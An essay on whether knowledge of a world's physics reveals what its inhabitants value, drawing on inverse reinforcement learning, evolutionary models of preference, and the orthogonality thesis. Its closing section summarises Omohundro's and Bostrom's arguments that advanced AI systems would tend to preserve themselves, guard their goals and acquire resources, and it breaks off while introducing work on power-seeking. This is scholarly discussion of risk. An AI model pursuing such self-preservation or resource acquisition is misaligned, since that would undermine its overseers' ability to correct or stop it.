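# How much knowledge of the physical world reveals about the values of its inhabitants

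## What is known and what is to be inferred

Inferring values from physics means using knowledge of a world's physics to work out what its inhabitants want. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, including people, animals and unknown creatures, and its values are the things it wants for their own sake. Labour economists try to infer what workers care about from their choices between job offers, and engineers do much the same with expert drivers (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). Philosophers have imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man but nothing about his mind. Researchers who speculate about life on other planets may know something of a world's physics but have no inhabitants to observe.

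### Four amounts of physical knowledge

These observers start with very different amounts of physical knowledge, and an answer that looks right for one can be hopeless for another. For example, a commuter might get off the bus one stop early every evening and walk the rest of the way home.

An observer with *laws only* knows the general physical laws of the world but nothing about any particular place or creature in it. The observer can say about the commuter only what is true of anything that lives and moves: she needs energy, she cannot be in two places at once, and she cannot use the same effort for two things. The question at this level is whether such general constraints imply anything about wanting.

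With *laws and conditions*, the observer also knows the habitat, including its resources, climate and dangers, but has not watched the inhabitants. For the commuter, the habitat is a town, with its hills, winter temperatures, traffic and places to get food. The observer might guess that people there keep warm and avoid lorries. The commuter's early exit from the bus is much harder to predict, since it adds a quarter of an hour to the journey and nothing in the town requires it. The question is then how tightly a habitat constrains what its inhabitants come to want.

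A *behaviour record* adds what the inhabitants do in every situation they meet. The observer knows that the commuter gets off early in rain as well as sunshine, that she stays on when she has heavy shopping, and that she kept walking during the month when the last stop cost nothing extra. This rules out saving on the fare as an explanation, but many others remain. She may want the exercise, some time alone, or a look at the river, or she may walk out of habit and want nothing from it. The observer can predict what she will do on an ordinary evening but still doesn't know why she does it.

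The *full physical record* covers every physical fact about the inhabitants, including how their brains, or whatever they have instead, work. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) describes such a record for an imagined man, Karl. It includes how he moves, what forces he exerts, what light, sound and chemicals he absorbs and emits, the same facts about each of his parts down to the charges of his particles, his physical history, and the causal dependences among all of these. From this record, the observer has to "solve for the rest", which is Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his sentences mean.

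No further measurement could help at this point. Lewis explicitly asks how, and to what extent, the physical facts *determine* what Karl wants, rather than how anyone could find out. He presupposes that two Karls who are exactly alike physically cannot differ in their desires, so where the physical facts leave a desire open, the desire itself is indeterminate. If an observer with a complete record of the commuter's brain and history still cannot tell whether the commuter wants exercise or solitude, then on this presupposition either the observer lacks a principle for interpreting the record or there is no fact about which of the two the commuter wants.

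### What counts as a value

Suppose the commuter walks for exercise because she wants to be healthy. Exercise is then an *instrumental goal*, something she wants because it helps her reach another goal. Health is a *final goal* if she wants it for itself, though she might want it for the sake of something else, such as seeing her grandchildren grow up. An observer can predict instrumental goals well without identifying the final goals behind them. Someone who predicts that creatures in a dry country will look for water is probably right about their behaviour, but has not yet established whether they value drinking itself, staying alive, or some project they must be alive to carry out.

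Economists have sometimes used a thinner notion of preference, on which preferring one thing to another is just being disposed to choose it. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice and drop all reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the proposal was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it, and a psychological reading now appears to dominate. Philosophers still disagree about what economists mean. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real phenomena on a par with electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Francesco Guala rejects both mentalism and behaviourism, and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and that many different underlying mechanisms could produce. If Samuelson's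 definition is right, a record of behaviour already contains the preferences and there is hardly anything to infer, whereas if preferences are mental states, the record is only evidence about them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held view is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter without wanting to. A common revision is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to that as well. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will make him double-fault may become disposed to serve that way because of that belief, even though he doesn't want to double-fault.

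Rival theories explain desire in terms of pleasure, things seeming good, where attention goes, or a kind of reward-driven learning. Some imply that a creature could have desires that no record of its behaviour would reveal. Galen Strawson, who favours the pleasure theory, thinks there could be creatures with feelings but no dispositions to act, and a complete record of their behaviour would be blank. On Timothy Schroeder's learning theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires, and an observer would have to look inside it to find them.

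### Prediction without knowledge of wants

Even when creatures act, it is possible to predict their behaviour without knowing what they want. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, develops a thought experiment of Robert Nozick's about Martians who are such good physicists that they can compute human affairs particle by particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern. All of those movements are ways for the broker to get something he wants.

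Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and learns that someone is on the way home, bringing the boss to dinner and stopping to buy a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts at once that a car will pull up within the hour and two people will get out, one holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating miles of traffic.

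People can also predict a thing's behaviour correctly by attributing wants to it that it doesn't have. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. If it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. The attribution adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

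*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do. To forecast behaviour in a changed environment, an observer needs to know the goals people actually have, and goals that merely reproduce today's behaviour are not enough. The commuter's record of getting off the bus early fits both a wish for exercise and a wish to see the river. If the bus company moves the last stop a kilometre back from her house, she can ride to the end and still get her exercise, but if she was walking to see the river, she will keep getting off early.

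### A world with two places

Formal work on the problem mostly models values as numbers, without a theory of desire. A very small world with one creature and two places, water and shade, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. At each step the creature either stays or moves to the other place, and moves always succeed.

The two places are the *states* of this world, and staying and going are the *actions*. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. Here every probability is 0 or 1, but if the path to the water flooded one time in five, going from the shade would lead to the water with probability 0.8. A *policy* is the rule for what an agent does in each state. This creature's policy is to go when it is in the shade and stay when it is at the water. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh,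 2016) distinguishes knowing a policy from having watched a single trajectory, or stretch of behaviour, which reveals the policy only for the states along it. If a creature starts at the water and never leaves, its behaviour doesn't show what it would do in the shade.

Nothing so far refers to wanting. That comes in with the *reward function*, a number for each state and action, which the agent is modelled as trying to accumulate. Suppose the creature gets 1 for every step it begins at the water and 0 for every step it begins in the shade. Later rewards count for less, at a rate that the *discount factor* $\gamma$ fixes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its face value, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and a reward ten steps away for about 0.35. The agent tries to make the discounted sum as large as possible:

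$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

A creature that stays at the water forever collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The table gives the total for each possible next move, assuming the creature does the best it can afterwards.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward now | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Stay | Water | 1 | 10 |
| Water | Go | Shade | 1 | 9.1 |
| Shade | Stay | Shade | 0 | 8.1 |
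| Shade | Go | Water | 0 | 9 |

Staying is the better choice when the creature is at the water, and going is better when it is in the shade, which matches what it does. This calculation derives a policy from dynamics and reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two others. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from dynamics and policy, and the paper's own theorem recovers approximate dynamics from the policy of an agent that is competent at many goals.

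The step from reward to policy relied on the assumption that the creature finds its best plan. Real agents forget, procrastinate and miscalculate. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore models this step separately as the *planner*, the process, rational or not, that turns an agent's reward function into its policy. Suppose the creature has the same rewards as before, but its planner compares only immediate rewards. In the shade, both actions give a reward of 0, so if the planner breaks ties in favour of staying, the creature sits in the shade forever, although water is the only thing it values. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function.

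### Identifiability and description length

An observer can work back to the reward only if it is *identifiable*. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single out one answer, apart from harmless differences. For instance, rewarding the creature with 7 at the water and 5 in the shade is harmlessly different from rewarding it with 1 and 0, since doubling every reward and adding 5 changes no choice that a reward-maximising agent makes. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify a policy from long observation by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, provided that every state keeps recurring. Kang gives a simple test for when rewards are not identifiable. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the data look the same under both, so no method that uses only those data can tell them apart, however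 much data it has.

When several answers fit the data equally well, it is natural to prefer the simplest. The *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which gives "simplest" an exact meaning. A line of code can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The same measure applies to policies, planners and reward functions written as strings. Description length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that switching languages changes all description lengths by at most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that one could rig a language so that a favourite answer has the one-character program "0". Arguments from simplicity therefore need a reasonable language, and what makes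 a language reasonable is an open problem.

### The main answers

Five answers to the question compete, and they do not all assume the same amount of physical knowledge.

- Natural selection shapes wants as well as bodies, so an observer who knows the laws and conditions of a world can predict much of what its evolved inhabitants value.
- Physics fixes which means serve which ends and leaves the ends open, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
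- An observer who knows the dynamics of a world can recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour, at least up to differences that further observation can narrow.
- Even a complete behaviour record is compatible with many different values, and choosing among them takes assumptions that no observation supplies.
- The full physical record, together with the principles by which people make sense of one another, settles what a creature wants as far as anything does.

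## The view that natural selection makes values predictable

In 1755 the philosopher Immanuel Kant tried to infer the character of the inhabitants of other planets from one physical fact, their distance from the sun. Newton's calculations implied that the outer planets consist of lighter matter than the inner ones, and Kant supposed that the bodies of their inhabitants do too. He thought that coarse, heavy matter makes thinking slow and confused, because thought depends on the body, and that confused thinkers give in to their senses. He explained both human error and human vice this way. On Jupiter and Saturn, he argued, minds would be so quick and clear that the pleasures of understanding would outweigh those of the senses. As support he cited Jupiter's ten-hour day, which would barely give a human time to sleep, dress and eat, and so had to suit a nimbler creature. He also wondered whether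 only Earth and perhaps Mars have sinners, since creatures farther from the sun might be too wise to sin and those closer to it too dull to be responsible for their actions.

Kant inferred values from physical laws and conditions, having observed only human beings. His reasoning fails at the step from how well creatures think to what they want, because he identified no process that would make a creature in a given place want one thing rather than another. Natural selection is such a process. Creatures whose wants lead them away from food or towards predators leave few descendants, so an observer who knows what it takes to survive and breed in a place already knows something about what its inhabitants want.

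In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers applies this reasoning to preferences that seem far from biological. He points out that nobody finds it odd to use natural selection to explain why most animals prefer mates of their own species. An animal that builds a nest or a burrow puts off a benefit, so patience has a long evolutionary history too. He grants that such models predict less well where culture matters, and finding out how much less requires field data on human societies.

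### Convergent evolution

Separate lineages often evolve similar traits under similar pressures, which biologists call convergent evolution. Birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects all evolved flight independently, and all with wings. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum explains that an animal in any atmosphere or ocean can move through the fluid by jumping, floating if it is light enough, or generating lift with a wing. Other traits are accidents. People have four limbs only because a four-finned fish crawled out of the sea almost 400 million years ago, and that fish could easily have had six fins. The forum essay *Alien Axiology* overlooks this difference when it predicts that most highly intelligent aliens will be humanoid, on the grounds that walking upright uses the fewest limbs.

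Kershenbaum extends the argument from bodies to behaviour. A slowed-down dolphin whistle sounds rather like a wolf's howl. Both species call over long distances through surroundings that distort sound, and varying the pitch preserves the message. He thinks some constraints come from the logic of selection rather than from physics, so that on any planet two creatures will cooperate if both gain by it. A species that can build a radio telescope must have had ancestors who benefited from curiosity and communication. He expects such a species to sing, dance and tell stories, because these activities held human groups together long before science existed.

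That last prediction is much shakier than the one about wings. Groups may need something to bind them, but the argument doesn't show that songs are nearly the only thing that can. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that music arose as a kind of accident, with no survival value of its own. If he is right, another species could face the same pressures and never develop songs.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2024) makes a bolder claim in *Meeting the Aliens*. He argues that if evolution has predictable outcomes on Earth, the same should hold everywhere, even on planets with much denser atmospheres or oceans hundreds of kilometres deep. He thinks it is possible to predict that aliens will develop agriculture and intelligence, how they will sense and move, and what social systems they will build. He expects these systems almost certainly to include eusociality, found in ants and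 honeybees, in which most members of a colony raise the young of others instead of breeding. Eusociality has evolved many times in insects and even in mammals.

Convergence of this kind gives an observer a list of likely ways to live, but to learn what a given species values, the observer still has to find out which of them it has taken up. A worker ant and a solitary hunting wasp, for example, may live in the same meadow and pursue very different things.

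In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the psychologists Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller (2017) try to predict particular motives. They argue that animals anywhere have to approach whatever helps them reproduce, such as food, shelter and mates, and avoid predators, pathogens and rivals. Shelter may be the shade of an acacia on the savannah or a salty outcrop on the sea floor of an icy moon, but animals can search for it in similar ways. Wherever life evolves, resources are likely to come in patches, because raw materials are unevenly spread and living things reproduce near where they already are. A forager therefore has to choose repeatedly between using up its current patch and looking for another.

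A forager does best to leave a patch when it yields less than the forager could average across the whole environment, including travel time. If a pool gives ten fish in the first hour, six in the second and three in the third, and the surroundings average five an hour, the forager should leave after the second hour. Many animals come close to this with simple rules, such as leaving when too long has passed since the last catch. People who used such a rule in a computer fishing task did nearly as well as possible.

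Todd and Miller expect such habits to spread from the search for food to the search for mates and then for ideas. An alien mathematician might abandon an unproductive line of thought much as its ancestors abandoned a pool with no fish. We would then know a good deal about the alien, but mostly how it searches rather than what it wants, because the same rule helps in finding both fish and proofs.

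### Care for relatives

Several mathematical models go further and derive the strength of a particular preference. The oldest concerns care for kin. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, state the rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. Altruism evolves if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is what the act costs the donor in offspring, $b$ is what the recipient gains, and $r$ is the relatedness between them. Suppose a rare gene inclines its bearers to help their relatives. Each act of help costs the gene $c$ copies through the donor. The recipient carries the same gene with probability $r$, so the act gains it $rb$ copies on average, and the gene spreads if the gain is larger. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so help between them has to bring more than twice what it costs. For half-siblings and grandchildren the figure is one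 quarter, and the benefit has to be more than four times the cost.

An observer could use this to predict how much a creature cares about its sister, but only after finding out $r$. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) calculate $r$ for siblings who each inherit a trait from one parent at random. It is one half if the parents are monogamous and one quarter if the siblings share a mother but have different fathers. A change in mating habits can thus halve the predicted concern for siblings without any change in the climate or the laws of nature. In a species that reproduces by cloning, $r$ would be 1. Kershenbaum concedes that nobody knows what aliens have for genes, and that if they are related to one another in some completely different way, their social life may be completely different too.

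### Patience

Rogers's model concerns how much creatures prefer a benefit now to a benefit later. A mother can give up a little of her own chance of survival so that her daughter will have a better chance later, when the daughter reaches the age that the mother is now. At that age the daughter can expect as many further children as the mother can expect today. In a population of constant size, the only difference that matters to selection is that the daughter carries half of the mother's genes, so the benefit to her has to be twice the cost. An investment must therefore double in one generation to be worth making. If a generation lasts $T$ years, the population grows at a rate $\rho$, and $i$ is the interest rate at which the mother is indifferent, then

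$$e^{iT} = 2e^{\rho T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad i = \frac{\ln 2}{T} + \rho.$$

The formula includes the population growth rate, $\rho$, because one birth is a smaller share of a larger population. Rogers takes $\rho$ to be about zero for most of human history. With the generation length of 28.9 years recorded in Taiwan in 1906, the formula gives 2.4% a year, which he says agrees reasonably well with actual long-term interest rates. A generation length of 28 years gives about 2.5%, and one of 5 years gives about 14%, so a species with the shorter generation should be more than five times as impatient, even if the two live side by side.

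Rogers also works out how impatience should vary with age when a mother does not know which relative will receive the benefit. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah and a standard table of death rates, he finds that a woman of twenty should discount a benefit delayed five years at 5.9% a year and one delayed twenty years at 3.2%. A benefit due when she is forty is then worth about half as much to her as the same benefit now. He can use recent figures in place of prehistoric birth records, which nobody has, because the relative fertility of women at different ages is much the same in every population without family planning. An observer of an unknown species would not have comparable figures to use.

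The 2% result has not held up well. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment on Rogers's paper of the same title, accept his approach and credit him with the idea that evolved preferences reflect "reproductive value", roughly what an individual can still contribute to later generations. But Rogers counts all expected offspring equally. When mothers hand down resources, a child who receives a lot has better prospects than a sibling who receives nothing, and the measure has to reflect that. In a simple example where people live at most three periods, parents guided by Rogers's measure save too little.

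Robson and Szentes also point out that the formula has to hold for mothers of different ages. A woman of twenty who saves for her newborn daughter waits twenty years until the daughter is her present age, and a woman of thirty waits thirty. For the savings to double in that time, they must grow by 3.5% a year in the first case and 2.3% in the second. No single interest rate can leave both women indifferent, so most mothers cannot be at the point of balance from which Rogers derives his figure. In a later paper, *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (2012), Robson, Szentes and Iantchev use reproductive value to model how a parent should divide resources between her own survival and her offspring. They find that younger individuals may well be "too impatient" and older ones "too patient", which they say matches observation.

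Another derivation starts from the timing of births. A creature that delays having offspring may die first, and the rest of the population grows in the meantime, so it should discount the future at the death rate plus the population growth rate. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, note that this predicted rate is too low. Estimates from living hunter-gatherers put yearly mortality during human evolution at between 1% for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds, with population growth near zero. Studies of people today find discount rates as high as 12 to 20%.

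Their explanation is that many dangers, such as droughts and epidemics, strike everyone at once. Suppose a population grows by 3% in ordinary years, when 2% of its members die, but a famine every fifty years kills nearly four fifths of them and cancels the growth. Mortality averages about 3.5% a year and long-run growth is zero, so the simple rule gives a discount rate of 3.5%. But a creature that delays a birth falls behind by 5% in every ordinary year, and it doesn't catch up in the famine, which kills early and late breeders alike. The evolved rate is therefore about 5%. Collins writes in *Impatience and aggregate risk* that creatures should discount for the years when no disaster strikes and the population grows quickly. Shared risk moves the prediction in the right direction, but only severe and frequent disasters would raise it from 4% to 20%.

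The models also differ on how discount rates change with age. In Rogers's model, children under thirteen discount slowly, young adults fast, and older adults at a rate in between. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped and lowest in the middle of life. Robson and Samuelson describe conditions under which the rates fall with age. These predictions are incompatible, even though demographers have recorded human births and deaths in great detail.

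### A Kantian motive

Kant's ethics has fared better than his astronomy in evolutionary theory. Alger and Weibull imagine a large population whose members meet in pairs. Each member has preferences that its partner cannot see, and acts on them. How many descendants it leaves depends on the payoff $\pi(x, y)$ that it earns by doing $x$ when its partner does $y$. They ask which preferences would survive, and the answer is a mixture of two motives:

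$$u(x, y) = (1 - \kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x).$$

The first term is the creature's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way, which reflects a version of Kant's rule to act only on principles one could will everybody to follow. The creature is purely selfish when $\kappa = 0$ and purely Kantian when $\kappa = 1$.

According to the theorem, the stable value of $\kappa$ equals the *assortativity* $\sigma$ of the population, the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another of its type. To see why, suppose nearly everyone does $x$ and a few mutants do $y$. A mutant meets another mutant with probability $\sigma$ and an ordinary member otherwise, so on average it earns $(1-\sigma)\,\pi(y, x) + \sigma\,\pi(y, y)$. This is the formula for $u$ with $\kappa = \sigma$. If the ordinary members already act to maximize that quantity, no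 mutant can do better by acting differently.

The effects on behaviour can be large. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 3, and a defector gets 7 against a cooperator's 2. Half-siblings have a $\sigma$ of one quarter, and those with the stable preferences always defect. Full siblings have a $\sigma$ of one half and cooperate two times out of three. Once $\sigma$ reaches two thirds, everybody always cooperates.

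Assortativity can arise without kinship. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, business students sometimes pick up new ethical views from a teacher. If classes have a hundred students, an average of forty adopt a new view, and half of all graduates go into business with a classmate, $\sigma$ is about 0.2. The same person can also have a high $\kappa$ at home and one near zero in the market. If members of different groups can recognise one another, the model predicts some morality within groups and none between them.

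However, the theorem determines only behaviour. The moral type has an advantage only over rivals that act differently, and a mutant that acts the same way for other reasons does just as well. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a rich person who can give money to a poor one. In their model, the ultimate reason for the gift is its effect on fitness, but they allow that a concern for fairness may motivate the giver.

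Ordinary altruism, which puts weight on the partner's actual payoff, is the obvious rival to the Kantian motive. Alger and Weibull stress that the two can lead to sharply different behaviour, which suggests that the Kantian motive should win wherever they differ. Akdeniz and her colleagues dispute this. They found that Kantian moralists sometimes pass the test for stability only because the game has no equilibrium of the required kind, so there are no payoffs to compare. They closed this loophole in two ways. Under the first, moralists and altruists sometimes behave differently, but then altruists can invade. Under the second, moralists resist invasion, but everything they do in equilibrium is also an equilibrium among altruists. An observer could therefore predict from $\sigma$ roughly how generous the creatures are and still not know whether they act on principle or out of affection.

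### What an observer has to know first

All these models promise to turn conditions into preferences, and the table lists which conditions they need.

| Model | Preference | Facts about life history and society | Facts about the habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's rule | Care for relatives | How traits pass to offspring; who mates with whom | Costs and benefits of helping |
| Rogers | Patience | Generation length; births and deaths at each age; population growth; relatedness of heirs | How far resources improve survival |
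| Robson and Samuelson | Patience | Population growth; ages at which creatures breed; death rates | How much danger strikes everyone at once |
| Alger and Weibull | Weight on the Kantian motive | Who meets whom; how new values spread; whether groups can recognise each other | None for the weight itself, though payoffs affect behaviour |

Most of the entries are facts about how a species lives, which can't be derived from general physical laws. An observer who knows only the habitat could best estimate shared risk, because a record of droughts and hard winters would show how often disaster strikes everyone at once.

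A defender can reply that habitats shape life histories too. Danger favours early breeding, so the observer might infer generation length from the habitat, and then patience from generation length. This probably works for comparisons between similar species. But a single savannah supports both mice and elephants, and Rogers's formula gives them very different rates. The observer would also need to know how a species makes its living, which is already a fact about the inhabitants.

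### Proxies for fitness

Even if we knew every input, what selection rewards would still differ from what creatures want. Hardly any animal wants to maximise its number of descendants. Animals want things that went along with having descendants in the past, and usually many different wants would have worked equally well.

Suppose a forest animal needs sugar, and the only source is a fruit that turns red and sweet when ripe. A taste for sweetness, a liking for red things, or a wish to eat whatever its mother ate would each lead the animal to the fruit. Because all three produce the same behaviour in the forest, selection does not favour one over the others. They lead to different behaviour only when something changes, such as when a red but bitter fruit arrives from elsewhere. An observer who knew the forest perfectly could predict that the animal will eat the fruit and still not know which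 of these the animal wants for its own sake.

Robson and Samuelson accept the premise. They write that people do not consider the reproductive consequences of each decision, and that evolution instead gave them preferences over goods such as food, shelter and status. In their view, the effects of those goods on reproduction shaped the preferences, so the way to understand them is to study the environment in which they evolved. This is a fair reply about trade-offs. If food next year was worth 5% less to an ancestor than food today, her descendants may well discount food at about that rate, whatever they like about eating. The reply does not help with the fruit example, where the candidate wants always led to the same object.

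Todd and Miller's work suggests a stronger answer. Evolution rarely builds a mechanism from scratch, because copying and altering an existing one is quicker, so new wants should retain features of old ones. An animal that already tracked sweetness in nectar would probably track it in fruit. This makes the set of realistic proxies much smaller than the set of possible ones. But to rule proxies out this way, an observer has to know what the animal's ancestors were like, and can't learn that from the present habitat. Todd and Miller also limit their argument to minds that evolved naturally. Once a species redesigns itself, the old evolutionary pathways may stop mattering, and any later selection, such as competition among expanding civilisations, would act on different material.

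Kershenbaum's reasoning about wings also suggests a limit on the proxies. If creatures can detect something they need by only one cue, every species with that need will have to respond to that cue. Damage to the body is a plausible case, since almost any creature that can act needs some way to register it and a strong tendency to make it stop. The objection still holds where there are many usable cues, as there are for a good mate or a trustworthy ally. So the view works best for wants closely tied to staying alive, which are also the wants an observer could most easily have guessed.

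### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould raised a doubt that is older than any of these models. He thought that if the history of life were replayed from the beginning, it would come out differently, most likely without human beings. Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II* similarly argues that intelligence looks more like a quirk of circumstance than a trend, because only one of the millions of lineages that have arisen in 600 million years of complex life has produced a technological civilisation.

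Conway Morris answers that evolution repeatedly reaches the same solutions, and that intelligence is as inevitable as camera eyes. He admits he is puzzled that searches for signals from other civilisations have found nothing. Some critics suspect that the intelligence of humans, dolphins and octopuses reflects their shared ancestry. Kershenbaum replies that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived some 800 million years ago, was "a little slime ball", and that few of its descendants are intelligent, though they include nearly all animals. He takes a position between Gould's and Conway Morris's. He thinks a replay of evolution would be different, but that anything tightly constrained by the laws of physics or evolution would come out the same.

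Much of this dispute is about whether intelligent creatures would appear at all, but Gould's worry is a bigger problem for predicting their values, because two species could both become intelligent and social and still differ in their values through an accident of history. Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014) describes a hypothetical species that became intelligent through deadly competition with another intelligent species, rather than through competition between bands of its own kind. Such a species might have evolved an automatic hostility to all other intelligent creatures and regard peace with them as insane. An observer who knew the planet's chemistry, climate and food supply, but not which of these rivalries had taken place there, could not tell whether its inhabitants had this hostility.

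## The view that physics fixes means and leaves ends open

Some philosophers think that physical facts settle which means serve which ends but leave the ends themselves open. On this view, an observer who knows any world's physics can predict much of what its inhabitants will need, but not what they ultimately want. For example, a species with an inborn hatred of all other intelligent creatures and a peaceful species would both need energy and materials, try to avoid destruction, and do better with accurate maps than with bad ones.

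### Belief and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Two engineers may agree on every fact about a river, including how a dam would affect the valley, while one wants to build the dam and the other wants to leave the river alone. If Hume was right, they could learn more about the river and still disagree about what to do, and an observer who knew all of a creature's beliefs might still not know its desires.

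Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a related claim, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could have enormous skill of this kind and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

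Bostrom adds some qualifications. A very unintelligent agent may lack the memory for a complex goal. A goal must connect with an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

He writes mainly about artificial agents, and he thinks evolved aliens would be easier to predict. He would not be very surprised if an intelligent alien had motives related to food, temperature, injury, predators or offspring, or if a social one resented free-riders. So he and the defenders of natural selection disagree less about evolved creatures than their slogans suggest.

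Bostrom warns against inferring what a creature values from the objects around it. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky points out that the artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and forgot to ask what a giant insect would find attractive.

### What a denier has to claim

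Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complicated for an agent to function with, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that, with those exceptions, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

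Armstrong argues by drawing out what someone who denies this view must believe. If there were a goal that no effective agent could have, no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an effective agent with that goal, and a human society with vast resources and a million years could not build one. A rich, highly motivated society also could not achieve the goal itself, since that society would be an effective agent with that goal. Armstrong finds this last consequence especially hard to reconcile with human nature.

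Armstrong also points out that a gun to the head can make people work hard at almost anything without changing their intelligence. A critic could reply that the hostage's final goal is still to stay alive. Armstrong answers by treating the gunman and the hostage as one system, which pursues the gunman's goal with the hostage's intelligence.

The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against a needlessly strong claim, that all superintelligences of human design would share one of a few goals. Denying the thesis requires only that some large categories of goals be out of reach, and Armstrong acknowledges that his argument is weaker against this more modest claim. The bigger limitation for an observer is that Armstrong's argument is about which agents can exist, while somebody who wants to know what the inhabitants of a particular planet value needs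 to know which goals are common there.

### Means that serve many ends

The more optimistic half of the view concerns instrumental goals. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves and clarify their goals unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom generalises the idea as *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

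He discusses five: continuing to exist, keeping one's current final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. The sand-counter has a reason to do all of these. It can't count sand if it no longer exists, and it would stop counting sand if it came to prefer counting shells.

Each of the five has exceptions, and Bostrom gives several. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. People sometimes change their final goals on purpose, as when someone who is not fond of children decides to have one and expects to come to love it. Handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose the more efficient mechanised looms. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken all the resources may have nothing left to acquire. An observer therefore needs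 to know an agent's circumstances as well as the laws of physics before relying on any of these predictions.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought that physics constrains how creatures think as well as what they need. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky 1985) starts from the limits of space, time and materials that every problem-solver faces. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A mind that did not group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. Minsky expected aliens to have the concept of a thing because it helps manage space and materials, and the concept of a goal because it helps manage time.

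Minsky also argues that simple ideas have few close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer. Most of the machines stopped, erased their data or looped forever. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, over and over, which is a rudimentary form of counting. Minsky concludes that any evolving mind that tries simple processes first will come across arithmetic, and that anything similar to arithmetic but not the same would be vastly more complicated.

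Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak", and he only suspects that they extend from arithmetic to causes and goals. Even if he is right, having the concept of a goal doesn't commit a creature to any particular goal. He grants that the concerns of very advanced aliens might be unintelligible to us, though he hopes we could still understand how they keep account of space and time.

### Why the path with more outcomes is usually better

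Checking whether some means serve most ends requires a way to count ends. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives one, which a fork in a path is enough to introduce.

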